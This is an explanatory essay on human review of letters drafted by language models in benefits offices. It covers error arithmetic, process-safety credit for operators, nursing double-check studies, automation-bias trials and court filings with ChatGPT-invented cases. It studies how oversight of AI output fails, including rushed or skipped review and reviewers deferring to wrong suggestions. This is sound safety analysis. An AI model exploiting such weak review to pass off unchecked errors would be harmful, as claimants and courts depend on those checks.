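Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to draft letters telling people whether they will receive a payment and why. A letter might state the wrong amount, cite a rule that does not exist or rest on a misreading of the evidence.

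Elimination means that caseworkers write the letters without the model. The Independent reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shelved a similar tool, Aigent, a prototype that summarised evidence for decision letters about disability payments. An office may lose less than it expects by going without the model. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment agency in which some staff edited follow-up questions that a model had drafted for claimants and employers. The staff liked the system, and its questions were much better than those in past records. Yet those who used it did no better and were no faster than unaided staff in the same trial. Drafting questions is a different job from writing decisions, and a stronger model might have done better, because privacy rules limited the researchers to models that the agency could run itself.

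Eliminating the model would remove its errors, but the office would still send some wrong letters because people make mistakes too. Magesh and colleagues cite a 44% error rate for food stamp refusals in the United States.

Substitution would replace free drafting with approved paragraphs. The caseworker picks the reason for the decision, and the software inserts wording that the office's lawyers have checked. Many of Colorado's adjudicators had built something similar for themselves, keeping banks of questions in spreadsheets to copy and adapt. The office could even let a model choose the paragraph. The model could not invent a rule, though it might choose the wrong paragraph.

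As an engineering control, the software could copy the name, amount and deadline from the case record and block any letter that did not match. The office could also deny the model permission to send letters or change payments. The software could also release only the exact version that a reviewer had approved. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented cases from an AI draft, but the uncorrected version reached the court. Someone has to clear blocked letters quickly, because delay is itself a hazard for a claimant who may be waiting for rent money.

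The administrative control is the rule that humans must review outputs. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* states that "All AI use is reviewed by humans", although the agency was describing experiments that had no access to customer-facing systems. Nevada has gone further by adopting AI for appeals over unemployment benefits. In March 2026 AP reported that the state's employment agency was introducing a $2.6 million Google tool, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI* reports that the agency's director promised no AI-written decision would go out without human review. If the reviewer disagrees with a draft, staff will revise it and investigate what went wrong.

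A proper review is difficult because of the time it takes. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that an employee needed three hours on average to go through a hearing and write a decision, while the tool could produce one within five minutes. A reviewer who goes back to the hearing and the policies will repeat much of the employee's work. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who said the tool would save time only if the review were very cursory. TechSpot put the backlog at more than 40,000 appeals, which would take more than 120,000 hours to clear by hand at three hours each.

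A backlog of that size is part of the hazard, even though it is not part of the model or the review rule. For this reason, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that designers should look for hazards in the whole system, including the institution around the software. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) warned that Nevada's staff might feel pressure to authorise decisions hastily.

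The closest equivalent to protective equipment would be a notice in the letter saying that a model drafted it and explaining how to challenge the decision. Like a respirator, the notice relies on the person at risk to use it properly. The claimant has to spot the error, understand the rules and appeal in time. In Nevada the model drafts decisions on claims already under appeal, and according to Fordham IPLJ, a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the appeal referee's. A claimant may therefore have little chance of correcting a factual mistake that the reviewer missed.

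The office can use several of these measures together. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy* (2019) tells hospital investigators to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for every cause of an accident. By that standard, matching letters to the case record would deal with wrong amounts, and approved paragraphs would deal with invented rules. Neither would catch misread evidence, so the caseworker should spend their time checking for that. When a mistake would be especially serious, a second caseworker could decide the claim before seeing the draft, much as two nurses separately calculate a high-risk dose.

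## How much risk a review step removes

A caseworker who checks a model's letters will find some of the mistakes and miss others. To estimate how many wrong letters still reach claimants, the benefits office needs four quantities: the number of letters the model drafts (N), the probability that a draft contains an error (p), the share of drafts that someone actually reviews (c), and the detection rate (d), which is the share of errors that reviewers notice in the drafts they review. If each wrong draft contains one error, errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed drafts, and reviewers correct everything they notice, then:

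undetected errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)

The model makes N × p errors. Reviewers catch an error only if they open the draft and notice the problem, so they catch a share c × d of the errors and miss the rest. This is simple arithmetic rather than an established safety formula, and the figures for the office below are illustrative.

Suppose the model drafts 10,000 letters a year and 2% contain an error. Staff review 90% of the drafts and notice 70% of the errors in them. Of the 200 letters with errors, staff review 180, catching 126 and missing 54. The other 20 go out unreviewed, so 74 letters with errors are sent in total. Those 20 would still go out even if reviewers caught every error in the drafts they read.

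### When the model improves

Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1%, and reviewers, who come across mistakes less often, notice only 50% of them. The model makes 100 errors, reviewers stop 45, and 55 wrong letters go out. Claimants are better off, although review now stops 45% of the errors instead of 63%. The detection rate would have to fall to about 29% before the office sent out as many wrong letters as with the old model.

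A review achieves less when its detection rate falls, even if people are at no greater risk. Here, the same hours of work now prevent 45 wrong letters instead of 126.

The gain can disappear if the office uses the better model to draft more letters. Suppose the office drafts 20,000 letters but can still review only 9,000. The model again makes 200 errors, and reviewers catch 45 of them. More than twice as many wrong letters go out as with the old model.

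### Serious errors and spoiled letters

The formula counts a misspelt name and a wrongly refused payment as one error each. In the original example, 150 of the 200 errors might be minor and 50 serious. If reviewers notice 80% of the minor errors but only 40% of the serious ones, the overall detection rate is still 70% and the office still sends 74 wrong letters. But 32 of those letters contain serious errors, almost two-thirds of the 50 the model made. An office that cares mostly about wrong refusals should do the calculation for wrong refusals alone.

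Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct letters. Of the 9,000 letters that staff review, 8,820 are correct. If reviewers wrongly changed one in 70 of those, they would introduce as many errors as they removed. With the better model, wrongly changing about one in 200 would be enough. A more accurate model therefore makes it more important that reviewers are right when they overrule it.

### Reviewer time

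At five minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 letters would take about 833 hours, roughly half a year's work for one full-time employee. Reviewing 90% of them takes 750 hours, or about six hours for every error caught. With the better model and the lower detection rate, reviewers spend nearly 17 hours for every error they catch.

In five minutes, a reviewer may be able to compare an amount with a case record but is unlikely to discover that a letter rests on misread evidence. If a proper review took even one hour, a third of the time Nevada's employees needed for an appeal decision, reviewing 10,000 letters would take 10,000 hours.

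Few offices can add staff whenever the model writes more, so many will have to ration review. If this office has only 400 hours, staff can review 4,800 letters at five minutes each and, at a 70% detection rate, will catch 67 of the original 200 errors. Spending 2.4 minutes on every letter instead would catch more errors only if staff still noticed more than about 34% of them while working at twice the speed.

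Choosing letters by risk could be better than either. If software could pick out 4,800 letters that contained 80% of the errors, reviewers working at the normal pace would catch 112. Here c must be the share of errors that fall in reviewed letters rather than the share of letters reviewed, because the share of errors is what matters for safety.

### How process safety credits a person

Chemical plants and fuel depots also rely on people to prevent accidents, and their engineers have conventions for how much to trust those people. In layer of protection analysis, a common method, an analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation begins, then multiplies that by the probability that each protection fails.

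Suppose workers fill a petrol tank 100 times a year and misjudge the level once in every 100 fillings, so a dangerous filling happens about once a year. A protection that fails one time in ten would cut overflows to about one every ten years. A second protection, equally reliable, would cut them to about one every 100 years if the two fail independently.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes a probability of 0.1 that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action when needed. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular monitoring, might reduce that to 0.01, but no lower. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, allows a company to claim that an alarm and the operator's response to it together reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims more must treat the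 combination as a safety instrumented system, a class of equipment with its own standard. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that Dow Chemical engineers developed to test whether a claim of a tenfold reduction is justified for an operator. The tool does not cover claims of a hundredfold reduction.

The office's review stops 63% of errors, which reduces the number of wrong letters by a factor of 2.7, well short of ten. As long as staff review only 90% of the letters, they would have to catch every error in those letters to achieve a tenfold reduction.

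The comparison also makes reviewers look too reliable, because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a reviewer usually has to notice it unaided. The nearest office equivalent would be software that flags a mismatch between the letter and the case record, leaving the reviewer to decide what to do. There is no good reason to assume that someone reading unflagged text will fail only one time in ten.

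The Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body of regulators and industry, set three conditions for crediting any layer of protection, including an alarm, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The layer must be effective, independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, and auditable. To be effective, it must include a way to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act in time. An alarm for a high tank level is therefore only part of a layer if there is no means of stopping the flow. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who can comment on a letter but cannot stop it from being sent is also only part of a layer.

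HSE also cites industry guidance for alarms that are formally part of a plant's safety systems. Such an alarm should stand out from others and stay visible while active. Operators need training in a simple written response, and the company should state and verify their workload. Offices would benefit from copying the workload condition, since a rule that someone must review every letter does little unless the office also states how many letters one person can review.

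More recently, consultants have asked for evidence about the operators themselves. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, would accept a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, explicit criteria for responding, and feedback on whether the response worked, and does not need other people to act as well. Otherwise the company has to support the figure with a calculation or with data from its own site, such as the results of drills. Someone who reviews a letter for misread evidence often has neither explicit criteria nor feedback.

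### Counting the same person twice

In the simplest form of layer of protection analysis, two protections that share a component count as one, and a human operator is a component. A more detailed analysis allows some sharing, but it limits the credited risk reduction to a factor of ten and requires the analyst to show that the protection is independent enough of the original failure. In an example from the Process Safety Leadership Group, the operator who normally controls the filling may still count as a protection if an automatic gauge fails and a separate alarm sounds, but that operator's response to a later alarm may not count if the problem began because the operator forgot to stop the filling.

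Offices could easily break this rule without noticing. A caseworker might write the request to the model, edit the draft, tick a box to confirm it is accurate and then approve the letter. A process diagram might show three checks, but if the caseworker has misunderstood the claim, all three will probably fail together. Checks by two people can also share a component, for instance if both compare the letter with a summary of the evidence that the same model wrote.

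### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the share of errors that both miss is 9% (0.3 × 0.3) only if the second reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first one missed.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted for the US nuclear regulator, adjusts for this by defining five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next person's. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, Boring and Gertman (2016) describe the resulting method, finalized in 1983, as the most widely used of its kind. In the formulas below, m is the probability that the second reviewer would miss an error when working independently. The last two columns use m = 0.3 for both reviewers.

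| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Value when m = 0.3 | Share of errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 0.335 | 10.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 0.40 | 12.0% |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 0.65 | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 30.0% |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer's chance of failure is halfway between the independent value and 100%. The pair then misses 19.5% of the errors, more than double the 9% you get by multiplying the two reviewers' independent failure rates. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence when several people check the same routine task in turn, and they give no credit for a third checker.

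Swain and Guttmann explain the levels of dependence with the example of someone checking their own tax return. Adding up a column of figures again in the same order has high dependence on the first attempt. Adding from the bottom up has low dependence, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Repeating the sums a day later without looking at the earlier work has practically none. But waiting a day helps much less if the person misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, because they will probably misunderstand it again. For mistakes like that, Swain and Guttmann would assume high or complete dependence.

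When two people review a letter, hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second removes one source of dependence, since neither can lean on the other's opinion. It does not help with an error that both find hard to see, such as a plausible misreading of a medical report. The AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

Swain and Guttmann also cite a 1969 experiment in which experienced inspectors looked for defects in electronic equipment. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about another 15%. If the inspections had been independent and equally good, the second would have found about 25%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected worse results in ordinary work, where later checkers may see the job as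 pointless.

In the benefits office, a second reviewer would have to reread almost 8,900 letters that the first had reviewed and left unchanged, which would take about 740 hours. Independent rereading would catch 38 of the 54 errors that the first reviewer missed. With high dependence between the two reviewers, it would catch only 19, taking about 39 hours per error. The office would do better to review the 1,000 letters that nobody opens, which would take 83 hours and catch 14 errors, or about six hours per error.

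These formulas are rough. Swain and Guttmann chose them because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants, called the values interim, and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that the formulas conflict with the laws of probability unless the two people are equally likely to fail. For example, if one error has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.04, the rarer error can accompany the common one at most 5.7% of the time, but the formula for complete dependence would make it certain. The formulas also leave out negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely, perhaps because it puts someone on guard. The 19.5% figure avoids the conflict because both reviewers miss 30%, but it depends on an analyst's judgement that "high" is the right level of dependence.

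### Estimates for people who check other people's work

Swain and Guttmann estimated the probability that a checker in a nuclear plant fails to notice someone else's error. For routine checks, it is 0.10 with a checklist or written procedure and 0.20 without one. It falls to 0.05 for a special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, and to 0.01 when the checker does something active, such as taking a measurement. By these estimates, a checker who takes a measurement misses a tenth as many errors as one who looks over the work with a checklist.

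The uncertainty is large, with a range of 0.10 to 0.90 for routine checks without written material. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspections and their own experience in weapons production. The factory inspectors in those studies found 30% to 90% of defects. They did worse when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when the inspection was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once, all of which may apply to someone reviewing letters from a good model. The estimates also assume that the checker can see the problem without having to interpret anything, which is not the case for misread evidence.

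Boring and Gertman warn against applying such figures to a different kind of work. For example, the method's error rates for routine tasks imply that a concert pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in one movement of a Mozart concerto, too many for a professional to keep working. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since collected data from plant operations, simulators and experiments for a newer method, but an office would still need figures for its own reviewers and letters.

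Swain and Guttmann's estimates for checkers apply only to checks that people carry out. In one assembly plant they describe, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part, then watch the assembler's meter during tightening. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the figure, and the assembler watched the inspector, not the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. The records would have shown a completed inspection. An analyst who gave it the usual 90% credit would have underestimated the chance of an undetected error by a factor of ten. A review like this should not count towards c in the office's formula.

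Some managers worry instead that staff take less care when they know someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann considered this a misconception, and knew of no case in the kind of work they studied where it outweighed the benefit of a checker. In the office, the share of the model's drafts that are wrong would have to rise from 2% to 5.4%, or 2.7 times as high, before review left claimants no better off. That could conceivably happen if managers accepted a much worse model because a person would check its drafts.

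### Replacing the illustrative figures

The office can get the number of letters from its own records, but it has to measure almost everything else. To estimate p, someone must compare a random sample of drafts with the evidence before any reviewer changes them. Signatures are not enough to estimate c, but records of how long each reviewer had the letter and case file open would at least reveal approvals that took a few seconds. To measure the detection rate, the office must test reviewers on letters with known errors and report the results for serious and minor errors separately. An office with two reviewers should also record how often both miss the same error, to replace the guess about dependence. Any office should count how often reviewers introduce errors into correct letters.

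The number of corrections reviewers make is the easiest figure to collect, but it cannot replace these measurements. If corrections fall from 126 a year to 45, the model may have improved to a 1% error rate while reviewers still notice half the errors, in which case 55 wrong letters go out. The count would also be 45 if the model had not improved and reviewers had begun to miss three-quarters of the errors, but then 155 wrong letters would go out. Someone has to examine letters that reviewers have already approved to tell which has happened.

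## Why reviewers miss errors they were asked to find

A children's hospital in Sydney required a second nurse to check most medicines before a child received them. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and recorded how each check went. A separate reviewer, who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose, then compared it with the child's chart to look for errors. This is the closest workplace parallel to a review rule for model outputs because it shows what a mandatory check achieves when people do carry it out.

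The rule required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse was supposed to review the order, the calculation and the preparation without hearing any details from the first. Nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1.0%. For 92.5% they made a primed check, in which one nurse told the other a detail that was meant to be checked, such as the name of the drug. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

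Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The count is high partly because it includes any departure from hospital policy or the manufacturer's instructions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the comparison is imprecise and a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average and cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

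Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and these had fewer errors than the rest (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference.

People may check more carefully when they have chosen to check, but the difference between optional and mandatory checks could also come from which nurses asked for checks and when. Nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check when they were not multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors with or without a colleague. The researchers adjusted for multitasking but could not adjust for how careful each nurse was. Optional checks may also have helped because nurses asked for them when in doubt about a dose, which is when a colleague is most useful. Nurses with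 less than two years' experience asked for more of them, possibly because they were unsure. The difference could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for mandatory and optional checks overlap widely.

### What a second nurse adds

Other research on double checks is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses complied. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety body, accepted that good studies were scarce but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively.

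Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks or do them less thoroughly, and how hospitals have tried to improve compliance. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, having no colleague available, and a belief that the dose carried little risk. Most of these are ward conditions that reminding nurses of the rule does not change.

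None of this shows whether a truly independent check would work. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised simulation published in March 2026, is the best test so far. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give simulated doses that contained planted errors. A nurse checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently caught 77.7%.

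If two checkers each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would have caught about 89%. The actual figure is very close to 77.5%, the result of Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence. The match may be partly luck, but the experiment also identified one reason for the shortfall. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this tendency to put in less effort when working with others social loafing. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from the double check, and their detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%.

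A check can also fail when both people look directly at the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

### Seeing the answer first

Priming changes the checker's task. To work out a dose, a nurse must read the order, find the child's weight and do the calculation. If the nurse hears "five millilitres" before looking at the syringe, they only have to decide whether it seems to hold that amount. If the calculation was wrong, the syringe will still match the stated dose, so the check won't reveal the error.

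Experiments on data entry show how much the method of checking can matter. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned participants to check typed data visually, by double entry or by reading it aloud. Visual checking means comparing the figures on the screen with the original sheet, and double entry means typing the data again and looking for mismatches between the two versions. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data. Priming is probably only part of the explanation, because reading aloud also caught more errors than visual checking. Forcing the checker to attend to every figure may matter just as much.

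People who review a model's draft see its answer before forming their own, unless they decide the case before opening the draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI recommendation reduced their over-reliance on it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw a model's analysis before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterwards, and the results were mixed. The trial gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised their answers scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the model's analysis first did significantly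 better. Both groups scored higher than physicians who used only conventional resources, who scored 75%.

This does not show that priming is harmless. The model averaged 87% when working alone, so relying on it usually helped, and a trial must include many wrong model answers to measure the danger. Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers primed the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model had gone first. A reviewer who shows a model their own conclusion before asking for its opinion may just get the same conclusion back.

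### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same effect in searches for road hazards and searches of medical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

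One likely cause is that someone who has looked at fifty clean images expects the next to be clean, and may need stronger evidence to decide otherwise. Mind wandering is another. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to this wandering. Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither helped. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did help but also caused more false alarms.

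These experiments used images, and finding a gun in a suitcase is a different task from noticing that a letter misstates a medical report. For text, the closest evidence comes from scientific peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. The rarity of such flaws may have contributed to this result, but the reviewers also had to read a long technical document and judge more than its correctness.

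In real work, the targets people search for are often rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers per thousand women screened for breast cancer. The benefits office's 2% error rate is also well below the target rates in most laboratory tasks. The visual experiments support the earlier assumption that reviewers would notice a smaller share of errors once the model improved, but the size of the drop for letters is unknown.

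### Automation bias

Priming can happen with any answer, including a colleague's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. It can develop when the machine is right many times in a row, so that checking turns up nothing and the person gradually checks less.

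*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that reproduced that sequence on a small scale. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences may somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists.

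The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Many review screens also make correction more work, since a reviewer can approve a draft with one click but must write a replacement to reject it.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker for professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it gave experts tasks that suited their work. The few studies that found it among experts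 doing realistic tasks found much less of it. Some of the published effect may therefore come from people who had no reason to check properly.

### Physicians reviewing a language model

Most of the trials with language models involve physicians, experts with strong reasons to care about mistakes. Reviewing replies to patients is the task most like checking an office's letters. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. If that range applies to each error, the detection rate was 25% to 35%.

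*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who already had training in AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

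That average includes the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups scored the same on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done unaided.

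In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw answers from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with citations to medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they were initially right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

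Physicians who began with the correct answer were much more likely to keep it when they thought that no citation supported the system's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23). The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, these physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the system's, and many of them abandoned a correct one.

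A reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same error without it, so agreement alone does not show over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 consultations that 13 Spanish family physicians conducted with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it suggested diagnoses as the physician talked. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because hard cases mislead people and models in similar ways. Seeing the suggestion could explain only the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant,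 but blinded physicians judged the diagnoses and the researchers published their data.

The Spanish comparison is a reason for caution in interpreting the other trials, because some reviewers who approve a model's mistake would have made the same mistake without seeing its draft. Hiding the draft from these reviewers would not help, but giving them better information might.

### Cases where people did not simply defer

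*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found little sign of over-reliance on PreA, a chatbot whose assessments specialists could use in their consultations. The researchers compared the specialists' clinical notes with those from consultations without the chatbot and could not reliably tell them apart. They took this as strong evidence that the specialists had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that the specialists would notice its errors. If the assessments usually matched what the specialists would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not the specialists checked the assessments, and a few copied mistakes might not show up in an overall comparison.

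People can also trust a machine too little. In a randomised study that *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes, 227 radiologists interpreted chest X-rays, and an image-reading AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Its advice did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Something similar may have happened in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), where access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although the model did better alone.

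In live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. They did not simply approve the drafts, but heavy editing does not prove that they caught the errors. A clinician can shorten a reply and make it friendlier without correcting a wrong dose.

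Review worked much better for notes produced by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that clinicians' checks cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Conditions were favourable because errors were common and a clinician who has just seen the patient can compare the note with their own memory of the conversation. Gaube and colleagues write that effective error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are and how able the overseer is to identify them. Both were probably high here. Even so, *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that is not on the page.

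### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations have a poor record as a remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures explained the AI's reasoning. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who found the system's citations supportive were more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

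*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A citation to a specific sentence in a claimant's file could meet that condition if the reviewer opens the file. A fluent paragraph about why the claim fails probably would not, because the reviewer would have to examine all the evidence to judge it.

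The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Because all of them had the training, the trial cannot show whether it raised their detection rate. The more experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. None of these trials compared reviewers who were warned about possible errors with reviewers who were not, so they provide no evidence that a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" helps.

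### What the experiments leave out

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most real work. They affected half the cases in the altered group in Pakistan, 30% of the mammograms after the initial ten, and 22% of the draft replies. The visual search results suggest that people would miss a larger share if only one output in a hundred were wrong. Reviewers who keep encountering mistakes may also become more suspicious than they would be at work. Both effects suggest that the experiments underestimate the share of errors reviewers miss in practice.

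Other differences could make real reviewers more careful. The cases were mostly fictional, so nobody's health was at risk, and a physician could not examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. Real clinicians may also face a complaint or a lawsuit if they approve something dangerous. But they must fit review around other duties, day after day, whereas the sessions in Pakistan lasted 75 minutes and Chanda's physicians answered only 16 questions each. It is unclear how much time pressure matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings as inconclusive and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

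The models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and if the mistakes they have eliminated are mainly the obvious ones, those that remain may be harder to see. Detection rates measured with older models may therefore overestimate how often reviewers catch mistakes made by newer ones.

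## Incidents in which required review was skipped or rushed

The experiments on review measure how many errors people miss when they are given an output to check, but in ordinary work the reviewer may not look at it at all. Several organisations have released AI-assisted documents without properly checking them, although they had a duty to do so. Court orders, letters and inspection findings record these cases in some detail. The useful questions about each case are what rule applied, whether anyone did the check, what a reviewer could have seen, and what changed afterwards.

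### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Federal rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The lawyer who signed this one also declared under penalty of perjury that it was true, but a colleague had researched and written it. The judge found that the signer had read it for flow and grammar and had looked up none of the cases (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). The signer had assumed that the work of a colleague of more than 25 years would be reliable.

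A search would have exposed the problem. The colleague knew of free websites that let users look up a decision by its citation. He searched for one of the invented cases and could not find it, though it is unclear whether he did so before or after the first filing. He assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to get because he did not believe ChatGPT could make up a case.

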